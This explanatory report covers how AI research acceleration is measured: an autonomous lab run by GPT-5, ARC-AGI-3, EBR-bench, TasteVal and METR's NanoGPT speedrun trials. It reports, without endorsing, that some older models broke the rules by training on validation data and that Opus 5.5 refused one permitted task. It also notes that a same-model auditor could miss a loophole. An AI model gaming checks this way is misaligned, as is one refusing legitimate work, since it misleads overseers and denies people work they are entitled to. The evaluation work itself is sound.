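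In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design plates of 78 mixtures, each repeated four times. Software checked that the laboratory could make the mixtures, robots ran the reactions and GPT-5 received the measurements. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures (more than 36,000, according to OpenAI's announcement). The researchers compared the results with the best mixture that another group, Olsen and colleagues, had published in 2025.

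| | Published mixture | Cheapest mixture from the GPT-5 project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 | −40% |
| Protein per litre | 2.39 g | 3.04 g | +27% |
| Cost per litre | $1,676 | about $1,283 | −23% |
| Lysate, share of volume | 30% | 25% | −17% |
| DNA concentration | 8.7 nM | 5 nM | −42% |

Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the published mixture. The new mixture uses less of both and still makes more protein, so the improvement looks real and useful. It is much less clear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5 choosing well.

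Much of the improvement may have come from running more reactions. Each reaction incubates for about 20 hours, so running all 29,527 in sequence would take 67 years. The robots finished in six months because hundreds of reactions shared each plate, but GPT-5 could revise its designs between rounds only five times. An ordinary optimiser, or random variation around a decent mixture, might also have found something good in nearly 30,000 attempts. The published record came from a different laboratory, so we can't use it to determine how much GPT-5's designs contributed or to calculate an acceleration factor.

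People also improved the process. After the third round, the team switched to a different DNA design and improved how it prepared the lysate. For the fourth round, it gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the record the model was trying to beat. Cost and yield then improved sharply, but because so many things changed at once, nobody can tell which change mattered most.

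Some of the gain came from reducing noise. In early plates, repeats of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, a problem GPT-5 recorded in its laboratory notes. Staff changed several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. The number of repeats needed to detect a given gain is proportional to the square of the variation, so this change cut the number by a factor of more than five, which is close to the median acceleration factor.

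The best evidence that GPT-5 contributed good ideas is its list of extra ingredients. It proposed more than 20, and several ended up in the best mixtures. It suggested some of the ingredients behind the published record before it had seen the paper reporting it. An ordinary optimiser could not have done this, because it searches only among the ingredients people give it. However, GPT-5 used its additions sparingly at first and more in the fourth round, when it had the paper.

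The experiment would have been much more informative if the team had reserved ten of the 78 places on each plate for mixtures from an ordinary optimiser and ten for random ones. The team could then have compared all three methods under the same conditions.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games from ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests of general intelligence. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then reach the goal. Every action is counted, so the test measures roughly how much experience a player needs to solve an unfamiliar problem.

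ARC Prize set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

Scores rose very quickly. When ARC Prize launched the test, every leading model it tried scored below 1%, according to R&D World. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

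Some of that progress came from better memory. A model plays through a harness, software that passes it the state of the game and controls what it remembers from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses older parts of long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores with each harness at several levels of reasoning effort.

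| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher at its lowest effort with the adapter than at maximum effort without it. The adapter also made runs cheaper. The best adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. Without the adapter, Astra loses the reasoning behind its earlier moves, so it presumably has to work out the same things again.

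The choice of harness also distorts comparisons between models. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model two months earlier. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower score came from the Standard harness and the higher one from the adapter. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had already objected to the 7.8% figure because the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after each action. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize lists 99.95% for GPT-6, far above Astra's score with the Standard harness, so at least some of the scores near 100% must depend on the adapter.

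Astra saves actions partly by thinking more between them. It wrote the rules of each game in its own compact notation and planned several moves ahead. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it built a small simulator for one maze game, checked the simulator's predictions against what happened, and added new rules as it met guards and patrols. The extra thinking uses more inference compute but reduces the number of experiments, which is worthwhile when experiments are expensive.

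The comparison with people has limits. ARC Prize did not select its players for skill at puzzles, so Astra beat a typical member of the public, not an expert. The action count also includes both exploring a game and carrying out the solution, and a player can save actions on either. Because the games are deterministic, a player never has to repeat a trial to check whether a result was luck.

### Learning a board game from experience

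ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a player works out a new game. EBR-bench, from Epoch AI, tests whether a player improves at a long, complicated game by playing it repeatedly. It uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The part used in the test has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gives the first results, from July. Leading models played up to 30 times, and their scores stayed roughly flat. They explored very little. Before each game, a player builds a deck of cards, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. Epoch AI counted 32 broad types of deck, yet models used their most-used type in at least half of their practice games, and some never tried another. When Epoch AI gave them an expert's advice, they achieved 2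 to 3.5 more objectives, so part of the problem was their failure to discover good strategies themselves.

Newer models learn from practice. In the current version of the test, described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays eight practice games and then two that count, and its score is the better of those two. To measure learning, Epoch AI compares this score with the same model's score when it plays only the two games that count. Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. In July, most gains from practice had been indistinguishable from zero or negative.

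On average, the best models now score higher than the median person, and they occasionally match the best person. The human results come from 13 people who were paid $30 an hour to play under similar conditions, some of whom already knew the game.

GPT-6 Astra did even better at first, with a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, Epoch AI reported in October. It did this by exploiting an overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players skip much of the planning that the test was meant to measure. Discovering how powerful the card was was arguably excellent exploration, since earlier models had used it without realising this. It also shows that an agent that is good at searching can get a perfect score without learning most of what the designers had in mind.

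Memory also has a large effect on scores. Models can hold only a limited number of tokens, which are short pieces of words, at once. When a game gets too long, the system replaces the older text with a summary in a step called compaction. Epoch AI tested models with compaction at 250,000 tokens and at about 90% of the most they could hold. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the smaller limit, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences amount to about two and a half to three objectives, roughly as much as most leading models gain from practice.

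An outside auditor, Generality Labs, argued in July that EBR-bench understates what models can learn. It found that agents' notes contained contradictions and irrelevant stories, and it suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined, because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. That seems reasonable for predicting how an agent will do without much help. But a company that wants its agents to learn from experiments can give them a better note-taking system, so the test may underestimate what such a company could achieve.

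### What carries over to AI research

The results on memory probably carry over best, because an agent that runs experiments for days has to remember what it tried and why. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) supports this on tasks much closer to real work. It gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, including scientific problems, machine learning and software engineering. Agents did better when they continued from their earlier experience than when they restarted, and a longer memory helped them retain what they had learned. New models' learning speed within a task had been doubling about every three months.

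The acceleration factors are harder to apply to AI research. Most come from a search over three to ten settings that people had already chosen, which resembles tuning the hyperparameters of a training run. AI researchers also have to decide what to vary. GPT-5's list of new ingredients is closer to that, but nobody has measured how many experiments it saved.

Measurement is in some ways easier in AI research. A computer can score a trained model automatically, whereas experts were still disputing the A-Lab's X-ray patterns well after its 17 days of experiments. A researcher can also stop a bad training run early, while the A-Lab has to heat a sample for four hours, let it cool and grind it up before it gets any data. But an automatic score can still reward the wrong thing, as the card in *Earthborne Rangers* did, and an agent that searches well is more likely to find such a flaw.

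The largest difference between automated laboratories and AI research is how easily each can run more experiments. A laboratory can't speed up a chemical reaction, but it can run hundreds on one plate, so it can test many more mixtures in almost the same time. AI training runs all draw on the same supply of chips. If a company already uses all of its chips, it can double the number of trial runs only by making each one half as large or by finding a way to run them more efficiently. It would therefore miss most of the gain that robots get from running more experiments, and would have to rely much more on choosing experiments well.

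## AI agents and human experts compared at equal experimental compute

TasteVal tests how well AI models and human experts choose experiments when both have the same chip for the same number of hours. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models and recruited 24 experts. By their estimate, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needs less than half the experimental compute of the best expert on each task. But the test has only eight tasks, all small, and the estimate depends on how the test defines success.

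### The Researcher and the Coder

Most tests of AI research give an agent a problem and score its final result, so an agent can do well either by choosing good experiments or by writing good code. TasteVal divides the work between two roles. The Researcher, the model or person being tested, decides what to try and describes each experiment in ordinary language, but cannot write or run experiment code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, turns the description into code, runs it on one H100 and reports the results. The Coder isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description.

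The Coder must do exactly what the description specifies. If an important detail is missing, it sends the experiment back without running it. Its reports contain results but no explanations or suggestions. Two other AI systems enforce this division of labor. One rejects descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the Coder, and the other rejects reports that contain advice.

An attempt ends after 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Only time when the GPU is busy counts towards the 40 hours, and the Researcher can run only one experiment at a time. After each submission, the Researcher sees a score on a validation set, data held back for checking progress. The final result comes from a separate test set whose scores stay hidden, so the Researcher gains little by fitting quirks of the validation data.

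The tasks involve text and images, and include choosing training data, training small language models, adapting existing models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote them from scratch and have not published them, so no model can have seen a solution. They also chose problems where the best possible score is far above what experts reach, which leaves room to measure better models. Because the tasks are unpublished, however, outsiders can't judge how closely they resemble real AI research.

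### An example task

In one task, which Jaffe and Sherburn published because they left it out of the test, the Researcher chooses 500 million tokens of text to train a language model with 33.5 million parameters. The text comes from a pool of about 5 billion tokens in nine languages. The training script is fixed apart from settings such as the learning rate. The score is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, averaged over the nine languages.

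Each language counts equally, but the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. It also contains a lot of spam, navigation menus and cookie notices. The Researcher therefore has to decide how to divide the 500 million tokens, how strictly to filter each language and how often to repeat the scarce text.

In the published exchange, the Researcher first asks for a baseline that gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, with documents taken in their original order and no filtering. If a language has too little text, the Coder should repeat it until the share is full, which for Zulu means repeating everything more than four times. The Researcher also asks for default training settings and a separate loss for each language.

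The first monitor approves the description because it leaves no research decisions open. The Coder writes a program to assemble the text, trains the model and scores it on the validation and test sets. The Researcher can follow the training curve during the run. At the end it receives the nine validation losses and their average, but not the test score.

The exchange ends there, but suppose the Zulu loss turned out much worse than the others. The model might be memorising the repeated text, in which case fewer repeats would help, or it might still need more training on Zulu. A run that changed only the number of repeats would help settle this. If the run also changed the filter, the score might improve, but the Researcher wouldn't know which change was responsible.

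### The expert baseline

The experts all had research experience directly related to their task and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reviewing the relevant research before starting. The experts worked with the same Coder and budgets as the models. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

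At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. This standard is demanding because a model's score is its average over six runs per task, while the human score is the best of about three people's. A model that matches the baseline is therefore probably well ahead of a typical specialist. The ban on AI assistance makes the baseline less demanding, though, because many AI researchers now work with AI tools, and an expert using them might beat both the model and the unaided experts.

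The experts also had to get used to working through a Coder whose code they couldn't see. The monitor rejected between five and six descriptions per attempt by the best experts, compared with about one for every two attempts by Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the rejected human descriptions lacked necessary detail. This probably didn't affect the comparison much, because rejected descriptions use no GPU time and the experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last 10 GPU-hours.

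### Two ways to score a run

The compute multiplier compares how much compute two runs need to reach the same score, while the performance multiplier compares how good their final results are. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate the performance multiplier by rescaling each task so that a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's final result scores 1. A model whose result is halfway between the two has a performance multiplier of 0.5.

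Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the compute multiplier compares the compute each run used to reach the weaker run's final score. The weaker run counts its whole budget, and the stronger run counts only the GPU-hours it took to first reach that score. Suppose both have a budget of 40 GPU-hours, the expert finishes at 1, and a model passes 1 after 20 GPU-hours and finishes at 1.5. The model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2, and its performance multiplier is 1.5. If a model instead finishes at a score that the expert reached after 10 GPU-hours, its compute multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

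Jaffe and Sherburn average compute multipliers across tasks using a geometric mean, so a model that is twice as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another has an average multiplier of 1.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with whichever of three references is closest to it in age: GPT-4 from 2023, the experts, or Claude Opus 5.0. They then convert the result into expert units, using models that they can measure reliably against two neighbouring references. They don't compare every model directly with the experts because all models that finish below the expert's first submission would then get the same multiplier, and a model that passes the expert's best score would get no credit for going further.

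The multiplier for Opus 5.5 therefore comes indirectly, from comparing Opus 5.5 with Opus 5.0 and then estimating how Opus 5.0 compares with the experts. The conversion assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every score. The ratios differed by up to a factor of nine between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn estimated a separate ratio for each task.

### Results

The table shows the expert baseline and ten of the models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

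| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) | 22 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 | 49 |
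| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 (0.11–0.79) | 37 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) | 85 |

Of the models in the standard set-up, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. The evidence that it beats the experts is good, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. Multipliers for the same model often differ between tasks by orders of magnitude, so the average depends heavily on which eight tasks the test includes. A model that scored 23 on one task and 0.23 on another would also have a geometric mean of 2.3.

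The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the experts' results. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results many times with different random selections of tasks and model runs, but kept the experts' results fixed. With only about three experts per task, one exceptional or unlucky expert could change the baseline considerably.

Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated this as missing data. When they scored everyone on the other seven tasks, its multiplier was 2.25.

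The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then. The interval for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months. Doubling every 3 months means growing 16-fold in a year. With a doubling time of 5 months, the yearly growth would be about fivefold, and with 1.7 months, more than a hundredfold.

Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether this trend depends on their choices by dropping the two newest models, comparing every model directly with the experts, and changing the rules for converting between references. The median estimate of the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. They also recalculated the scores as if each attempt had ended earlier. With any budget from 10 to 40 GPU-hours, the multiplier for Opus 5.5 was between 2.0 and 2.4.

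The performance multiplier shows no such acceleration. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (interval 8.4 to 29.8 months), with no significant break in the trend.

### Why only one measure accelerated

Diminishing returns can explain much of the difference. Suppose the expert's score after h GPU-hours is

score = ln(1 + h) / ln(41)

This invented curve starts at 0 and reaches 1 after 40 hours. The expert reaches 0.5 after 5.4 hours and 0.9 after 27.3 hours, so the last tenth of the score takes almost a third of the 40 hours.

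A model that finishes at 0.5 has a compute multiplier of 5.4/40, or about 0.14, and one that finishes at 0.9 has a multiplier of 27.3/40, or about 0.68. The second model's final score is less than twice as high, but its compute multiplier is five times as high. The same thing happens above the expert's level. A model that moves along this curve twice as fast as the expert reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.18, so doubling the efficiency improves the final score by only 18%.

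The table shows how quickly the compute multiplier would grow at each level if the models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months, as in TasteVal, and the invented curve described every task.

| Final score, relative to the expert | Compute multiplier | Time for the compute multiplier to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 9.5 months |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 6.6 months |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3.8 months |
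| 1.14 | 1.70 | 3.4 months |

The compute multiplier grows faster even though the models' rate of progress hasn't changed, because equal improvements save more GPU-hours as the expert's curve flattens. The curve is invented, but it isn't far from the real results. On this curve, GPT-5.2's performance multiplier of 0.70 would imply a compute multiplier of 0.31, and TasteVal measured 0.28.

The recent fast growth may therefore not come from a new training method or any other sudden change in December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn's statistical test compares one straight trend with two, so it can't distinguish a sudden break from a trend that gradually steepens. The saving in GPU-hours is the same under either explanation. But if diminishing returns caused the acceleration, extending the 3-month trend requires assuming that final scores will keep improving at the same rate and that the curve will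 keep its shape.

### Which measure matters for research speed

The compute multiplier is usually the better measure of research speed, because a company aiming for a certain level of capability needs to know how much sooner it will get there with the same chips. Getting there sooner lets it build on that result and start the next project earlier.

The performance multiplier also depends on which starting solution is scored as zero, and that choice is arbitrary. Suppose the expert reaches a loss of 3.5 and a model reaches 3.4. If the weak starting solution has a loss of 4.0, the model's performance multiplier is 1.2. If it has a loss of 3.6, the multiplier is 2. The choice of starting solution doesn't affect how long each of them took to reach 3.5, so it doesn't change a direct comparison of their compute.

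However, the compute multiplier can exaggerate the practical value of a small improvement. When an expert's progress has almost stopped, the expert may need many more GPU-hours to match a slightly better result. A company might not continue that long, because it could move its chips to a more promising problem. A multiplier measured at 40 GPU-hours best predicts research speed if real projects usually continue until they reach a similar point of diminishing returns.

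### How models and experts worked

The best experts proposed about twice as many experiments as Opus 5.5, but these counts are hard to compare. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, people usually changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 put several training runs in a single experiment. The experts also cancelled more than five experiments per attempt, while Opus 5.5 cancelled between one and two. Successive halving saves a lot of compute by stopping weak runs early, so the models may still have room to improve by cancelling more of theirs.

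The experts were also better at judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert used the first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

The models did surprisingly well despite rarely repeating experiments, probably in part because TasteVal's tasks were deliberately chosen to have little noise in their scoring. Every repeat uses some of the 40 GPU-hours, and when noise is low, it seldom changes what the Researcher should do next, so skipping repeats can be efficient. In noisier research, an agent that skipped repeats would adopt many changes that do nothing.

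### None of the submissions was an invention

To see what kinds of ideas the models used, Jaffe and Sherburn had another model, Claude Fable 5.0, search the published literature and sort 540 official submissions (30 from each of 18 models) into four classes.

- **Tuned** submissions follow an existing recipe and adjust its settings.
- **Composed** submissions combine several published methods in a way that nobody seems to have published.
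- **Modified** submissions change the structure of at least one published method.
- **Invented** submissions contain at least one structural part that does not exist in the literature.

In the multilingual task, for instance, finding a better learning rate would count as Tuned. Combining a published spam filter with a published rule for balancing languages would probably count as Composed.

No submission qualified as Invented. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked about 1,600 more experiments, including failed ideas, from the most efficient tenth of runs and found no inventions. Most submissions were Tuned in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 and Composed in runs above that level. For each model older than GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 submissions was Modified.

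The experts didn't invent any new methods either. Of their official submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. With a single GPU and 40 hours, combining known methods well may be the best strategy. TasteVal therefore gives little information about whether models could invent a method when a problem requires one, but it does show that they have become much better at the kind of work experts chose to do under the same limits.

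### Does the set-up hold the models back?

Dividing the work between a Researcher and a Coder could disadvantage models, since an agent might learn from writing the code and reading its own logs. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs on all eight tasks. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through a separate Coder. The intervals overlap almost completely, so there is no sign that the division hides much of the model's ability. The comparison is imperfect because the separate Coder used lower reasoning effort.

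The single agent did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to act on random differences in the validation score. It also cost about half as much, at $101 per attempt compared with $190.

### Taking away the score

The models' reliance on a clear score is a more serious limitation. TasteVal gives the Researcher a validation score that closely resembles the hidden test score. Researchers at AI companies often have to devise their own measure of progress and may find out much later that it was misleading.

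Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the Researcher knew that its submission would be scored, but not how, and had no validation data. On these tasks, the compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, but both multipliers fell by roughly half, which makes the effect more believable.

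In nearly all of these runs, the model put together its own test data to measure progress. Opus 5.0 tended to look for public datasets that it thought would resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that part often predicted the test score poorly. Guessing what the final evaluation will reward is a useful research skill, and the newer model seems to be better at it.

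The experts never attempted the messy versions, so 0.54 compares a model without the score to people who had it. Experts would presumably do worse without the score too, which makes 0.54 a lower bound on how the model would compare with them under equal conditions, but nobody has measured how much worse they would do. The results give no evidence that messy tasks would change the growth rate, since the older and newer models lost similar proportions.

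### Checking for cheating

A precise score can also lead a model to cheat. An auditor based on Opus 5.5 checked the records of every run for submissions that broke the rules. Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed each one it flagged and discarded the confirmed violations. The most common violation was training on the validation set. The auditor flagged no official submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest effort, but it flagged as many as 8% or 10% of those from some older models.

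The manual check is reassuring, but it covered only the submissions that the auditor flagged. If Opus 5.5 used a loophole that the auditor, another copy of Opus 5.5, considered legitimate, the submission could still count as a success.

### What the test may overstate

The small scale of the tasks is the main reason to doubt that a multiplier of 2.3 would hold inside an AI company. Every experiment fits on one GPU, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. A researcher can try an idea, see clearly whether it helped and try something else the same day. At a leading company, a run may use thousands of GPUs, and the result that matters may arrive weeks later.

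Small experiments can also mislead. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements to AI training help little or even do harm at small scale, and become valuable only with much more compute. In its hypothetical example, one design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run with 100,000 times as much compute. In TasteVal, a Researcher should reject such a design if something else gives a factor of 1.2 on one GPU. A company that rejected it for the same reason would miss the much larger gain in its large training runs. TasteVal rewards finding what works at small scale, so it doesn't test whether a model can predict which results will carry over to larger scales.

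The tasks also lack other difficulties, such as having to coordinate with colleagues whose work is changing at the same time. Jaffe and Sherburn score their tasks on 16 features that make real work messy. The average is 7.5, about twice the 3.7 for a well-known set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But they acknowledge that the features their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research.

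TasteVal also gives every Researcher a fixed problem, so it doesn't test judgment about which projects are worth doing, where models seem to be weaker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among the researchers themselves. But the test measures agreement with people, so a model could lose points for disagreeing with them even when it was right.

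Comparing proposals with later research avoids relying on reviewers' opinions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the field but fell far behind human communities in the concrete approaches they proposed. However, an excellent idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would score badly on this measure. Still, both tests suggest that a model could be better than experts at solving a given problem but worse at choosing one. A company that put such a model in charge of its whole research programme might get much less than 2.3 times as much from its chips.

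### What the test may understate

Jaffe and Sherburn made only limited efforts to get the best performance from the models. They used a simple set-up for the Researcher, and the Coder was an older model than the best Researchers. A company that depended on these agents would presumably put more work into both. AI companies also may not be training models specifically to design experiments yet. If the current ability is a by-product of general improvement, direct training could raise it further.

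An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including all the AI systems involved and GPU time at $2.50 an hour. An attempt by an expert cost $9,123, about 32 times as much, mostly because the experts earned $119 an hour and typically worked for 67 hours.

For the price of one expert attempt, a company could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result. But those runs would use 1,280 GPU-hours instead of 40, so the comparison would no longer be at equal experimental compute. If chips are the scarce resource, the company would have to spend the money on more thinking within the same 40 GPU-hours. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.0 tended to do better when it thought more between experiments, but they did not test anything close to a thirtyfold increase in spending.

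## How agents' results change as their budget grows

TasteVal limits each attempt to 40 GPU-hours, but a company can let an agent run experiments for weeks. Whether the extra compute is worth using depends on how quickly the gains shrink as the budget grows. Most of the evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Some agents found no real improvements, while one closed most of the gap to the human record.

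### Early leads that people overtook

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, compared agents and human experts on AI research tasks at different budgets. Agents did better at small budgets, and the experts did better at large ones. METR notes that PaperBench, a 2025 test of reproducing AI papers, showed the same pattern. The agents of that time worked quickly but seem to have run out of useful ideas sooner than people did.

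TasteVal no longer shows this pattern, since Opus 5.5 had about the same lead over the experts at 10 GPU-hours as at 40. But research on a new problem is still at an early stage after 40 GPU-hours, when improvements are much easier to find than in code that dozens of specialists have been tuning for two years.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a simple explanation for early leads that disappear. They treat the possible improvements to a program as apples on a tree. People can reach every apple eventually. An agent picks faster for the same money, but only up to a certain height. The share of apples still on the tree is

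remaining = λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

where λ is the share within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples, with r_A = 0.5 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000. The agent then finds low apples five times as fast per dollar as people do.

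| Spending | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 16% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 25% | 18% |
| $4,400 | 36% | 36% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |

With a budget of $4,400, the agent does as well as people. Spending another $4,400 raises its total only from 36% to 40%, while people would reach 59%. Even when an agent matches a person, adding a second agent can therefore help less than adding a second person.

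The best plan is to pay for the agent first and switch to people when the next dollar would achieve the same with either. That happens when spending on the agent reaches

(1/r_A) × ln[ λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H) ]

or about $1,960 in this example. Spending $1,960 on the agent and the other $2,440 on people finds 41% of the apples, compared with 36% for either alone.

The model also predicts that an agent's results will depend on who worked on the code before. People find the improvements an agent could make and the ones it couldn't at the same rate, so after they have worked on the code, the agent can still find the same share of what remains. Earlier agents find only the improvements within their ability, which leaves little for the next agent of similar ability. A more capable agent can find improvements that earlier ones couldn't, so progress from agents alone should come in jumps as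 companies release new AI models.

If the apples are improvements to AI itself, picking them can extend the next agent's reach. Suppose a small increase h in reach exposes f × h more apples, and each apple adds β to the next agent's reach. The next increase is then βf × h, so the increases grow if βf is greater than 1. Cunningham and Shetty offer this version as a proof of concept and don't estimate f or β. They also leave out the cost of experiments and the possibility that a human discovery creates new low apples for agents to pick.

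### The price of a 1% speedup

In the main track of the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until it reaches a fixed loss. Everyone uses eight H100s, and the fastest training time wins. Each record starts from the previous one, so the contest is a public history of what people tried and how much it helped. METR counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of them are credited to an AI system alongside a person. METR judged none of the ideas behind these four to be deep, but the ideas behind many recent human records aren't deep either.

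METR used this history to measure the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people would achieve equal gains. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

To estimate what people would achieve, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours and gained 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model's estimates for all the records, scaled up to match the contributors' reports, gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. This figure excludes the work behind the papers that contributors borrowed from. It also excludes background thinking, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year. Including that would roughly double the time per record.

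METR then started six models from record 78, which trains in 85.56 seconds. Each model had 32 H100s, five days, and about $10,000 to spend on inference and experiments combined. METR reran every solution reported as an improvement at least 40 more times. The reruns showed no improvement from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, which had only picked out lucky runs. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

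Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon. When it had spent $3,300, its code was about 1.3% faster than the starting record. People would achieve about the same speedup with that money, at a rate of $2,500 per 1%. By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had reached only about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human labour should buy about 4%.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
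|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the highest price, Opus 4.8 crosses the human line at a speedup of 1.4%, barely more than at the middle price, because its progress has nearly stopped by then. At the lowest price, it crosses at 0.12%, before it has found much of a speedup. The final gains of 1% to 1.5% are therefore more reliable than any of the horizons.

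In these runs, plenty of compute for experiments didn't make up for weak ideas. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, or $7,000 to $9,000 of a $10,000 budget. One human contributor spent about $3,000 on computing for 18 records, mostly on a single GPU. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one contributor told METR. METR thinks the agents used their GPUs inefficiently, but it doubts that a cheaper set-up would have increased the final speedup.

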